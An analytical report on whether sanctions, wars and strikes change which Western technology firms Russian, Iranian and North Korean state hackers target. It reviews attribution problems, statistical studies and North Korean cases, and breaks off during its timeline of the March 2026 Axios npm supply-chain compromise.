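# How sanctions, strikes and wars change which Western technology firms Russia, Iran and North Korea attack

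## The three states, and how to tell whether a crisis changed their targets

Russia, Iran and North Korea all have organisations whose job is to break into foreign computer systems, and Western technology companies have long been among their victims. All three states are also in some form of conflict with the West. The United Nations has had sanctions on North Korea since 2006. Western governments imposed sweeping sanctions and export controls (rules that ban or limit selling certain goods, software or knowledge abroad) on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it again in 2026.

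A state in that position may hack, spy on or threaten companies from the countries it blames. It is harder to tell whether the crisis changes its targeting, meaning whom it attacks, how and for what purpose, because all three states also hack in years without a crisis. The answer matters to frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable AI models, because governments increasingly treat their products as strategic goods.

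### Who does the hacking

Russia has three intelligence services that hack. The UK government's *Profile* (2025), a policy paper on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, names three GRU units with hackers. Unit 26165 steals information and sometimes leaks it. Unit 74455, better known as Sandworm, specialises in destruction. Unit 29155 has a newer hacking wing, which the British government considers ill-disciplined. The SVR, the foreign intelligence service, concentrates on quiet spying. The FSB, the state security agency that succeeded the KGB, also works abroad. According to *Russia's FSB malign activity* (UK government, 2023), the FSB's Centre 16 has targeted energy, aviation and government networks, and hackers under its Centre 18 have targeted British politicians.

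Iran divides its hacking between the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that answers to the Supreme Leader and is separate from the regular army, and the civilian Ministry of Intelligence and Security. North Korea's main hacking body is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military's foreign intelligence agency, whose hackers both spy and steal money.

Other hackers' ties to the state are harder to determine. Hacktivist groups, whose members claim a political cause, may be independent or fronts for a state. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) describes a Russian spectrum that runs from hackers whom the intelligence services commission, through criminal gangs that the state tolerates, to companies that rent out servers without asking how they will be used. A group's relationship with the state can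 also change. The GRU's Unit 74455 probably helped to create Cyber Army of Russia Reborn around the start of the 2022 invasion, according to *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an advisory from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, and its American and allied partners. By September 2024 the group's administrators had grown unhappy with the GRU's money and support, and they helped to set up a new group outside the GRU's control.

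### The methods

The cheapest method is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website or service with traffic so that users cannot reach it. Service normally returns once the flood stops. A wiper does lasting harm by erasing data or disabling machines. Cyber espionage means breaking into computers to copy information without damaging them, and it works only as long as nobody notices. In a supply-chain attack, hackers tamper with software that many firms use, which exposes all of them at once. According to the UK government, the FSB's Centre 16 did this in 2013 by hiding malicious code in a software package from a European maker of industrial controllers.

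One operation can combine several of these. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson, but at the power plant the attackers first spent a long time inside the network, stealing operational information and gaining control of privileged accounts. They then launched a wiper, which the plant's security software blocked.

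### Five motives

Retaliation is an attack meant to punish or answer a particular act. Retaliatory attacks tend to use fast, visible methods. For example, Hakmeh and colleagues report that the group NoName057(16) timed waves of DDoS attacks to announcements of sanctions or military aid. CISA and its partners say the group was created by a youth centre that the Kremlin established.

War also increases a state's need for intelligence. As the Russian advance in Ukraine stalled, the GRU's Unit 26165 turned to tracking foreign aid. It tapped internet-connected cameras near ports, train stations and border crossings in Ukraine, Moldova and 11 NATO countries. The UK government lists technology companies among the targets of the wider campaign, and these firms were useful for what they could reveal about the war.

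Substitution means hacking to steal what sanctions or export controls stop a state from buying. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips makes stolen chip designs more valuable, although they are of limited use to a country without the factories to make the chips. Stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would be a clearer example of substitution, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

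Revenue matters most to North Korea, which sanctions have cut off from ordinary trade. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, and its IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and send their wages home.

The remaining explanation is opportunism, where hackers attack a victim because it is exposed, whoever it happens to be. The CISA advisory describes how pro-Russian hacktivists do this to industrial equipment. They scan the internet for devices with an open remote-control connection, guess the password, change some settings and record the screen. They look up which company they have hacked only afterwards. A crisis can produce many more of these attacks by drawing in volunteers and giving them an audience, even if nobody chose any of the victims for a political reason.

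Distinguishing between motives is useful because each should lead to a different set of victims. Retaliation should hit companies visibly tied to the offending act, soon after it happens. Intelligence-gathering should reach suppliers, telecoms and transport firms. Substitution should target the makers of restricted goods, and theft for revenue should target whoever holds money that is easy to move. Opportunistic attacks should depend only on which firms have weak security.

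### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to separate a real change in targeting from an apparent one:

1. Did the number of attacks change against a baseline?
2. Did the mix of victims change?
3. Did the method change?
4. Would the attack have happened anyway?

A baseline is the number of attacks one would have expected without the crisis, and it is easy to get wrong when attacks are already rising. Clipea (2026), in *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics*, compared 2,250 politically motivated cyber incidents between January 2020 and April 2025 with about 1.5 million recorded events of political violence and protest, month by month. Worldwide, the correlation was about 0.59, where 1 means the two move in lockstep and 0 means they show no such link. Clipea cautions that both were growing over those years anyway, which could account for part of the correlation. The link mostly disappears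 for single countries. The correlation between attacks launched from Russia and violence inside Russia was 0.02, and for North Korea it was slightly negative. Iran was a partial exception at 0.45.

These country figures are a poor test of whether crises matter, because Russia fights its war mostly on Ukrainian soil and a new sanctions package does not appear in data on violence. The figures do show that a global upward trend proves little about any one state. The busiest month in the cyber data was January 2024, almost two years after the invasion.

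The number of attacks can stay flat while the victims change, as when a fixed number of spies switch from one industry to another, so each industry's share of attacks matters as well as the total. When a group adopts a new method, the timing matters too. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn began with DDoS attacks in 2022 and claimed its first break-ins to industrial equipment, at a European wastewater plant and two American dairy farms, in October and November 2023, more than a year and a half after the invasion.

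The hardest thing to establish is whether an attack would have happened anyway, and the best evidence is usually when the intruders first got in. Sophisticated destructive attacks take months or longer to prepare, as Nikita Shah points out in *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS during the 2026 war. If such an attack comes a few days after an air strike, the hackers were probably inside already. In that case, the crisis may explain why they launched the attack but not why they chose that company. Comparing victims also helps. If firms with no connection to the conflict are hit as often as firms that supply one of the armies, the attackers are probably not choosing targets because of that connection.

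### How the counts go wrong

Hacktivists want attention, and according to the CISA advisory they "regularly make false or exaggerated claims". In an invented example of how such claims affect the numbers, a country comes under air attack, and someone later learns everything that happened online in the month before and the month after.

| | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks that hacktivists claim | 20 | 120 |
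| Of these, false claims or recycled old leaks | 8 | 70 |
| Of these, websites briefly knocked offline | 8 | 46 |
| Of these, real break-ins | 4 | 4 |
| Break-ins by spies, which nobody claims | 6 | 6 |

A count of claims would show a rise of 500 percent, even though there were ten real break-ins in both months. The only change was that more websites were taken down, which is the least harmful method of attack. The same doubt applies to the percentage surge reported around the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Counting claims can also miss a real increase. If the spies' break-ins had doubled to twelve, the count of claims would have been the same.

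Espionage is often discovered late. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days in the 2025 cases of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that intrusions with one stealthy backdoor averaged 393 days, while companies commonly keep their network logs for only 90. By the time a company with 90 days of logs finds the intruder, it may have no record of whether the break-in came before or after the crisis.

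Databases have the same problem. The one Clipea used often dates an incident by its first detection, so an old break-in found during a war can look like a wartime attack. In the same data, disruptive incidents tracked physical violence more closely than data theft and leaking did (0.64 against 0.35). Disruption may respond more to war, or people may just notice it on the day it happens. Publication adds a further delay. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed only in August 2026 that the December campaign had hit a second heat and power plant.

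The third source of error is commercial. Security firms see their own customers best, and they publish partly to win new ones. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined 629 public reports from these firms, issued between 2009 and 2018. Only 13 percent discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, who can rarely afford the firms' services. The reports understate how often these groups are attacked. In one phishing campaign linked to the GRU's Unit 26165, civil society made up 21 percent of the targets, second only to governments, but only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on that unit mentioned civil society.

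Security firms have the most reason to write about attacks on technology companies, which biases their reports towards these victims. High-tech companies accounted for 17 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, making them the most frequent victims, ahead of finance. Hackers may have shifted towards technology, or more technology companies may have called Mandiant. The timing of reports is also suspect. The security firm SecureWorks published its first report on a Unit 26165 phishing campaign one day after a rival revealed the same unit's breach of the Democratic National Committee in 2016. A crisis that puts a country in the headlines tends to produce more reports about its hackers, even if their attacks have not increased.

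### Attribution

All four questions assume that someone knows who carried out the attack. Working out who did it, and for whom, is called attribution, and even well-resourced investigators disagree. The security firm ESET (2026) examined the wiper from the Polish attack and blamed Sandworm, with medium confidence, because the wiper resembled Sandworm's earlier ones. ESET also pointed to the tenth anniversary of Sandworm's attack on the Ukrainian power grid, although that attack fell on 23 December and the Polish one on the 29th. CERT Polska examined the servers and routers the attackers had used and found a strong overlap with a different group, Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) identified as part of the FSB's Centre 16.

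The two governments' verdict took until July. As Ormiston (2026) reported for Euronews, Britain and the European Union then announced joint sanctions and accused the FSB. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* names Centre 16. (It also says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, where the Polish investigators had written about heating.)

Whether the attack marks a change in method depends on who carried it out. CERT Polska called it the first publicly described destructive act by Static Tundra, a group known for spying, so if the FSB did it, a Russian service changed its method. It would not be a change for Sandworm, which has been sabotaging power systems since 2015.

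Some attackers disguise who they are. Sandworm posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers when it sabotaged the 2018 Winter Olympics. Analysts also make their own mistakes, and many wrongly believed that Anonymous Sudan, the group behind the 2023 attacks on ChatGPT, was a Russian front.

The reasoning can also be circular. Hakmeh and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft and the security firm Recorded Future look for signs of state involvement in, among other things, a group's choice of targets and the timing of its attacks. If analysts link a group to Russia partly because it attacks when the West announces sanctions, that timing is weak evidence that Russia retaliates for sanctions. The evidence is much stronger when analysts link the group to the state in other ways, such as through payments, shared servers or the names of the people who ran it.

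## Do sanctions and export controls lead to more hacking? Two statistical studies

A single case rarely shows whether a state would have attacked anyway. Statistical studies can help by comparing many sanctions decisions, including those after which nothing happened. Lutscher (2020), in the political science dissertation *Censor & Contend*, found that denial-of-service attacks usually do not rise after sanctions. Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, found that countries under export sanctions spy on the countries imposing them about two and a half times as much as otherwise expected. The first result is fairly convincing. The second is a solid correlation, but the evidence that sanctions cause the spying is weaker.

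### Denial-of-service attacks after sanctions

Lutscher counted attacks from internet traffic rather than from press reports, which multiply in a crisis whether or not attacks do. His data came from CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California, San Diego. Many attackers forge the return addresses on the requests they send, picking the addresses at random, and the victim's server replies to those addresses. CAIDA detects attacks by monitoring a block of about one in every 256 internet addresses, where some of these replies arrive. If a server answered 100,000 forged requests, CAIDA would receive about 390 of the replies.

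This method detects small and failed attacks that newspapers would not report, but it misses attacks that do not use random forged addresses. It shows which server was attacked, and so roughly which country the server is in, but not who attacked it.

Lutscher counted daily attacks on servers in the United States and the European Union from April 2008 to the end of 2015 and matched the counts to sanctions. In that period, the United States threatened sanctions 29 times and imposed them 28 times, and the EU threatened them 20 times and imposed them 23 times.

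He separated threatened sanctions from imposed ones to test different motives. A government that uses cyberattacks to bargain should attack when it hears the threat, while it can still avoid the sanctions. Angry citizens and patriotic hackers are more likely to react once the sanctions are in force.

His statistical model predicts each day's change in the number of attacks from the changes over the previous two weeks, and from whether sanctions were threatened or imposed that day or during those two weeks. He ran it separately for the periods before and after early 2012, when the number of attacks jumped for reasons unrelated to sanctions.

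Threats of sanctions made no detectable difference to the number of attacks, and sanctions in general made little. The exception was American sanctions after early 2012 against technologically advanced countries, identified by an index of internet and telecoms development. Attacks on servers in the United States rose after these sanctions and peaked 11 days later. The rise was larger with a stricter definition of "advanced", and it did not appear in worldwide attack numbers, so it was not just part of a global increase.

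There are good reasons to be cautious about this exception. Lutscher ran eight main models (two sanctioning powers, two periods, and either all sanctions or only those against advanced countries). If sanctions had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 34 percent chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold. The tests were not independent, so that figure is only a rough guide. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, since one version of the model implied almost 37,000 extra attacks and another about 5,000. Lutscher also got much the same result when he replaced the technology index with income per person, so the exception may reflect a country's wealth rather than its technology.

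The biggest problem is that the result depends heavily on one country, Russia. Without the 2014 sanctions on Russia in the data, the pattern looks similar but is no longer statistically significant.

### Russia in March 2014

The United States imposed its first sanctions over Crimea on 6 March 2014. Attacks on American servers peaked 11 days later, on 17 March, which explains the 11-day delay in the model. But 17 March was also the day after Russia's referendum in Crimea and the day the United States tightened the sanctions. The attackers may have been reacting to any of these events.

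The pattern elsewhere makes a link with sanctions more plausible. Attacks on the EU were highest on the day it imposed its own sanctions. Attacks on Canada rose sharply when it did the same, and attacks on Australia rose when it backed an American resolution at the UN Security Council.

Lutscher thinks patriotic hackers and ordinary citizens were more likely to be responsible than the Russian government. News outlets linked a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut to attacks on NATO websites on 16 March and on Estonia's foreign ministry three days later. Google searches in Russia for "denial-of-service attack" also rose and fell with the attacks on the United States (a correlation of 0.56) and the EU (0.51). This is suggestive, but people also search for a term because it is in the news.

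Some of the victims may have had little to do with sanctions. Ukrainian websites often run on servers in the United States or Europe, and an attack on one of them counts as an attack on the country where the server is. Lutscher accepts that this explains some of the increase. It also means that an American hosting company can be attacked because of its customers.

Lutscher's method could also miss a small campaign. Most denial-of-service attacks are ordinary crime, and by the end of the period the United States was receiving thousands of them a day, so attacks on a few dozen banks could go unnoticed in the total. His result is good evidence that sanctions do not regularly set off a broad wave of attacks, but it cannot rule out retaliation against a handful of carefully chosen companies.

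### Spying by countries under export sanctions

Yoo and Lee studied espionage from 2001 to 2020. Each row of their data covers one possible attacker, one possible victim and one year (a "directed country-pair year"), so North Korea spying on South Korea in 2016 and South Korea spying on North Korea in 2016 are separate rows. Roughly 194 countries form more than 37,000 pairs a year, which gives 747,716 rows over the two decades. The standard model uses 711,044 of them.

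Each row records how many known espionage incidents the first country carried out against the second that year, and whether the second had export sanctions on the first. Nearly all rows have zero incidents.

Comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned pairs directly would be misleading, because countries tend to sanction their enemies, and enemies spy on each other anyway. Yoo and Lee controlled for the causes they could measure, including strategic rivalry, armed conflict, democracy, earlier espionage and the attacker's cyber capacity. They used two-stage residual inclusion to address causes they could not measure.

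In the first stage, they estimated how likely each country was to be under export sanctions from each other country. They based the estimate on three main predictors, known as instruments:

- whether the sanctions existed the year before
- how similarly the two countries voted in the UN General Assembly
- how much one country depended on trade with the other

The residual is the outcome minus the prediction. If the first stage gives a 70 percent chance of sanctions, the residual is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when sanctions exist and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 when they don't. It reflects influences on sanctions that the predictors leave out, such as a secret dispute between the two governments.

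The second stage predicts the number of espionage incidents, with the residual as an extra variable:

expected incidents = exp(a + b × sanctions + c × residual + controls)

If a secret dispute causes both the sanctions and the spying, the residual should capture the dispute's influence and make *b* a more accurate measure of the effect of sanctions. The method works only if the instruments affect spying solely through sanctions.

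In the standard model, *b* was 0.927. Because the model is exponential, this means sanctions multiply the expected number of incidents by exp(0.927), or 2.53. The standard error was 0.383, so the 95 percent confidence interval for this multiplier is wide, from about 1.2 to 5.4.

Yoo and Lee also tried several other versions of the model:

| Version | Coefficient | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.927 | 2.53 |
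| No correction for unmeasured causes | 0.948 | 2.58 |
| No adjustment for differences between years | 0.798 | 2.22 |
| Only neighbouring countries and pairs with a major power | 1.054 | 2.87 |
| Only rows with complete data | 0.940 | 2.56 |
| Data theft in a different incident database | 0.672 | 1.96 |

The last version uses EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which includes attackers with no link to a state. All six estimates are positive and statistically significant, so the correlation does not depend on any one model.

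Rivalry matters far more than sanctions. Strategic rivals had an estimated 139 times as many recorded incidents between them as other pairs of countries (a coefficient of 4.937). Armed conflict was associated with 5.6 times as many incidents, but this estimate was not statistically significant in the standard model. It was significant among pairs of countries that are neighbours or include a major power.

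### Why a large increase can still be a small risk

A multiplier doesn't measure how common spying was to begin with, so this example uses an invented starting rate of 4 recorded incidents in every 10,000 years for two countries with no rivalry. The multipliers below are from Yoo and Lee's standard model.

| Relationship | No export sanctions | Export sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Not rivals | One incident in 2,500 years | One in about 990 years |
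| Strategic rivals | One incident in 18 years | One in 7 years |

Sanctions multiply the risk by the same factor in both rows. That adds several incidents in a generation for the rivals, but the change for the first pair is too small to notice.

The risk to any one company is smaller still. If the victim country has 500 technology firms and each incident hits one of them at random, a firm's annual risk from the sanctioned rival rises from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 3,500. But spies choose their targets. If one firm attracts a fifth of the incidents, its annual risk rises from 1.1 percent to 2.8 percent. Companies that have something a sanctioned state badly wants therefore have much more reason to worry than the average firm. All of these figures cover only recorded incidents, and the true number of break-ins would be higher.

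### Do the sanctions cause the spying?

All three instruments have problems. UN votes partly reflect how hostile two governments are, and hostile governments have many reasons to spy on each other. Yoo and Lee cite research that links trade patterns directly to economic espionage. Last year's sanctions may have prompted a hacking campaign that continues this year.

Sanctions often last for years, so last year's sanctions also predict this year's very well. The first stage may therefore largely reproduce the data that the correction was meant to fix. That could explain why the estimate barely changed, from 0.948 without the correction to 0.927 with it. The article has no table of first-stage results, so readers cannot check how much each instrument contributes.

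Yoo and Lee conclude that unmeasured causes are not systematically biasing their result, because the residual's coefficient was not statistically significant. But the coefficient was 0.201 with a standard error of 0.741, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.25 to 1.65. That range is wide enough to include unmeasured causes with a larger effect than sanctions, so the test does not rule out bias.

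Rivalry is also hard to control for because the model treats it as a yes-or-no variable, so a tense relationship and a near-war count the same. Yoo and Lee chose not to give each country pair its own baseline, citing research that such baselines can introduce bias when past events influence later ones. That choice is defensible, but much of the result may therefore come from comparing different pairs, such as North Korea and the United States with Norway and Brazil. A company trying to predict what will follow the next sanctions package would learn more from comparing the same two countries before and after sanctions.

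Cause and effect may also run the other way, because governments sometimes impose sanctions in response to technology theft. Yoo and Lee argue that sanctions for hacking usually freeze the assets of particular people or organisations, whereas export controls serve broader strategic aims. That difference makes reverse causation less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

Yoo and Lee warn that many espionage campaigns never become public, which makes the results less certain. These missing incidents could also bias the estimate upward if countries expose more of the hacking done by states they have sanctioned. Suppose two states each break into 20 networks in the same country. If that country exposes 2 of the break-ins by a state it trades with freely and 5 by a state it has sanctioned, the data will show 2.5 times as much spying by the sanctioned state. The sanctioning side often does the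 attribution, and it has political reasons to publicise what it finds. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, written by the creators of the main incident dataset, presents the dataset as a tool for studying four American adversaries: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Researchers who look hardest at those countries will find more of their hacking.

Some errors could make the estimate smaller than the true effect. The sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, although Washington restricted sales of sensitive technology to China well before then. China's theft of data on the F-35 fighter jet, reported in 2009, therefore counts as spying by an unsanctioned country.

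A less serious objection is that hacking increased in general. Schulze and Erdle, in *What Motivates Cyberattacks*, found a modest correlation between the number of publicly known software flaws and the number of cyberattacks from 2000 to 2024, strongest after a one-year delay. More flaws give every hacker more opportunities. Yoo and Lee's standard model adjusts for differences between years, which should remove most of the effect of a worldwide trend like this.

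### Is it substitution?

Even if sanctions do cause more spying, the spies may not be trying to replace what their country can no longer buy. Yoo and Lee counted all recorded cyber espionage by one country against another, including break-ins at the US State Department. A government under sanctions has an obvious interest in reading the emails of the officials who decide on them, and this would raise the count even if technology theft did not increase.

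To show substitution, one would need to know what the hackers took and whether the sanctions covered it. Yoo and Lee address this through case studies of North Korea and China. They describe China turning towards technology theft after the United States tightened its export rules in 2007, and cite a report that Chinese hackers stepped up attacks on American semiconductor firms after the chip restrictions of 2022. But export controls are clearly not the only influence on the number of recorded attacks. Recorded Chinese espionage against the United States fell sharply in 2016, while American controls remained in place. Yoo and Lee suggest that the cause may have been an agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi in September 2015 to stop stealing trade secrets, although sceptics think China only changed its tactics.

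Yoo and Lee cite research by the political scientist William Akoto for the finding that espionage is more likely between countries with similar industries. This complicates the theory that spying mainly makes up for missing technology, which might suggest that countries with very different industries spy on each other most. Akoto tested that expectation in *Who spies on whom?* (American University, 2024), and the evidence did not support it. This pattern makes sense if a country needs its own engineers and factories to use what it steals. Spying to replace missing technology should then be most common where a sanctioned state already has a capable industry that lacks a few crucial pieces.

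Neither study provides much evidence about technology companies, because Lutscher sorted victims by the country their servers were in, and Yoo and Lee sorted them by the country that was spied on. Lutscher's data also end in 2015 and Yoo and Lee's main analysis ends in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the wars with Iran.

### Patchy retaliation, steadier spying

The two results are compatible. Flooding a website is a quick way to show anger, and the anger may fade within days or never produce an attack. A country under export sanctions needs the missing technology for as long as the sanctions last, so its spies have a reason to keep working. Lutscher made a similar distinction in *Iranian Cyberattacks*, a short article based on his research, after an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. He thought Tehran was unlikely to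 respond with large disruptive cyberattacks. He expected protest attacks by citizens and pro-government groups, and described Iran's espionage as part of a long-term strategy.

However, the findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Lutscher looked for a change in the two weeks after an announcement, while Yoo and Lee compared many countries using yearly data. If sanctions led to a few days of increased spying, the yearly data could not show when it happened. Sanctioned countries might also launch more denial-of-service attacks all year round, which Lutscher's method was not designed to detect.

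Newer evidence on denial-of-service attacks includes some clear cases of retaliation. In June 2022 Lithuania applied EU sanctions to goods travelling by rail to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory cut off from the rest of the country. Bankauskaite describes in *Cyber warfare kindles a wave of Lithuanian deep tech* how the pro-Russian group Killnet demanded that the transit continue and attacked targets including the tax authority, the police and the state energy company. The demand makes this look like an attempt at coercion, which Lutscher found little sign of in his data. The victims Bankauskaite names were public bodies and a state-owned company, not technology firms.

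Researchers now have better data. Alvarez (2025), in *Societal Cost DDoS Attacks*, used the attack logs of the pro-Russian group NoName057(16). The logs show whom the group chose to attack, so researchers no longer have to guess who was behind each flood of traffic. Like Hakmeh and colleagues, Alvarez links the timing of the attacks to sanctions and military aid. But a group that attacks often will hit someone in the same week as a sanctions announcement even if it ignores the news. To find out whether sanctions make a difference, researchers would need to use these logs to compare the days after an announcement with ordinary days, as Lutscher did with his data.

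## North Korea: standing sanctions, Sony in 2014 and the software attack that reached OpenAI in 2026

The clearest case of North Korean retaliation against a Western company is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, a Hollywood studio, which was provoked by a comedy film rather than by sanctions. Since then North Korean hackers have mostly gone after money and weapons technology, and the pace of their attacks is hard to connect to any particular crisis. One of these attacks reached OpenAI in March 2026 because OpenAI used a free piece of software that many other companies also used.

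### Sony Pictures, 2014

In 2014 Sony was preparing to release *The Interview*, a film in which the CIA recruits two journalists to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. The North Korean government objected strongly, but Sony went ahead.

On 24 November, Sony's employees arrived at work to find a red skeleton on their screens and a message from hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace. The hackers had already copied a vast amount of data, and their wiper destroyed about 70 percent of the company's computers, according to Friedman's *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare*. Sony shut down its entire network, and its staff used pens, paper and phones instead. The hackers leaked embarrassing internal emails. Employees later alleged in a lawsuit that the breach had exposed the personal information of at least 15,000 current and former staff.

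In the message on the screens, the hackers told Sony to obey but did not mention *The Interview*. Later threats were of violence against Sony's executives and employees, and against cinema owners, if the film came out. Sony cancelled the planned cinema premiere and chose a limited digital release.

On 19 December the FBI publicly blamed the North Korean government for the Sony hack but withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources. Levine (2014), in *FBI Blames North Korea for Sony Hacking*, reported for ABC News that the FBI believed North Korea wanted to hurt an American business and suppress free expression.

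This looks very much like retaliation. The hackers attacked the company that made the film a month before its release and tried to stop the release. They must have broken in well before 24 November, since copying so much data takes time. That is still consistent with retaliation, because studios announce films long in advance and North Korea had months to prepare.

The sanctions came afterwards, on 2 January 2015, when President Obama signed an order under which the Treasury cut off three North Korean organisations and ten officials from the American financial system. Friedman writes that Pyongyang seemed "largely unmoved" and attributes this to how isolated the country already was.

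### Money and weapons designs

US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony attack and two others that had nothing to do with insults to Kim. In February 2016, hackers sent malicious emails to employees of Bangladesh's central bank and reached the computers it used for international transfers. They then sent fake instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept some of its reserves. They tried to steal more than $1 billion and stole $81 million. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries and demanded payment in Bitcoin.

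UN sanctions were closing off North Korea's legal income in the same two years, but the new measures came too late to have started this turn towards money. The Security Council passed its main resolution of early 2016 on 2 March, about a month after the Bangladesh theft. It imposed full bans on North Korean exports of coal, seafood and textiles in August and September 2017, after WannaCry. North Korea had lived with milder sanctions since 2006, though, and may have expected harsher ones. The new measures gave it more reason to keep stealing.

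The case for a link between sanctions and espionage is stronger. Besides their regression on export sanctions, Yoo and Lee wrote a case study comparing North Korea's known spying with the UN's restrictions on what other countries could sell it. The important change in these restrictions was a "catch-all" rule covering goods with both civilian and military uses. Such a rule lets a government block a sale that might help a weapons programme even if the item is on no official list.

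| Year | UN restrictions | North Korean hacking in Yoo and Lee's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Resolution 1695 covers missile-related goods | Rare until 2012; thefts of South Korean chemical safety data in 2007 and 2008 |
| 2013 | Resolution 2094 introduces an optional catch-all rule | A sharp rise begins; by 2016 the hackers have F-15 fighter blueprints and documents on nuclear power plants |
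| 2016 | Resolution 2270 makes the catch-all rule mandatory | Break-ins at South Korean defence firms and at Daewoo Shipbuilding, with thefts of technology for delivering nuclear weapons |
| 2021 | No new resolution | Attacks on Daewoo Shipbuilding again, a nuclear research institute and an aircraft maker |

This is more direct evidence of substitution than the regression, because it shows that the hackers took fighter blueprints and nuclear delivery technology, which North Korea could not have bought.

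It is less clear whether the resolutions caused the rises, because both the 2013 and 2016 resolutions were responses to nuclear tests. A government speeding up its weapons programme will test more bombs, which brings sanctions, and will also want more foreign weapons technology, which its hackers can steal. Spying and sanctions would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

Yoo and Lee also quote Kim's call in March 2013 to "break through the blockade" as a sign of what he intended. But in the passage they cite, he was calling for more varied foreign trade, which is a different way around sanctions. Almost all the victims they name are South Korean. The two Koreas have never signed a peace treaty, and the North would spy on the South's defence industry under any sanctions regime. The case study therefore provides little evidence about Western technology companies.

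The best official source on Western victims is CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), an advisory about Andariel, a group within North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. The FBI and other American agencies issued it on 25 July 2024 with South Korea's intelligence service and national police and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (CISA, 2024). It describes Andariel as mainly attacking defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations, according to the passage MeriTalk quotes, and as seeking technical information for North Korea's military and nuclear programmes.

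Semafor's *North Korean ‘cyber espionage’ campaign to steal military, nuclear secrets exposed* (2024) lists victims in the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan and India. India's inclusion suggests that Andariel picks companies more for the technology they hold than for their government's policy, because India has had diplomatic relations with North Korea for decades and is not one of its main adversaries. The group also attacked American health care organisations with ransomware to pay for its espionage, so a hospital could become a victim without having any connection to weapons.

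### Do new sanctions or tensions change the pace?

There is little sign that North Korea's hacking for money depends on new UN sanctions. The Security Council last tightened its sanctions significantly in December 2017, and Russia and China vetoed a further round in 2022, yet the thefts have become larger. In September 2026 thieves took $351.6 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Bitget, more than four times the haul from Bangladesh and the largest cryptocurrency theft of the year up to then. The exchange's chief blamed North Korea (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*). The growth of cryptocurrency probably explains much of the difference, because exchanges now hold far more money that hackers can move without a bank's help.

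The United States has kept adding its own sanctions, with rounds in November 2025, March 2026 and October 2026. In announcing the November round, the Treasury called the scale of North Korea's hacking "unmatched" by any other country, according to The Hacker News (2025). The sanctions may have made the stolen money harder to launder, but the thefts have not visibly slowed or clearly surged after them.

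There is no good evidence that military tension matters either. Clipea's figures cannot show whether it does, because North Korea's crises mostly consist of missile tests and military exercises rather than violence inside the country. A better test would compare break-ins in the weeks before and after each missile test or round of sanctions.

### The Axios compromise, March 2026

Axios, which is unrelated to the news site, is a free software library that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. Programmers download it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Google counts more than 100 million Axios downloads a week, while Microsoft counts more than 70 million. Anyone who controls the Axios account on npm can therefore send code to a very large number of companies.

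The attackers got that control by deceiving one person, the lead maintainer, who described the deception in a post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, channels with copied LinkedIn posts and what he presumes were fake staff profiles. He then joined a Microsoft Teams video meeting, apparently with several people, and saw a notice that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which was malware that gave the attackers remote control of his machine and access to his npm login.

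The attack itself moved quickly (all times are UTC):

- **30 March, 05:57:** the attackers publish a harmless package called plain-crypto-js, so that it will have some history by the time anyone looks at it.
- **31 March, 00:21:** they publish Axios 1.14.1, which requires a new, malicious version of plain-crypto-js. A second poisoned version, Axios 0.30.4, follows at about 01:00.
- **Around 01:00:** outsiders notice and post warnings on the project's page. The attackers use the maintainer's account to delete them.
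- **01:38:** another member of the project publicly points out the deleted warnings and contacts npm.
- **03:15:** npm removes the poisoned versions, just under three hours after the first one appeared.

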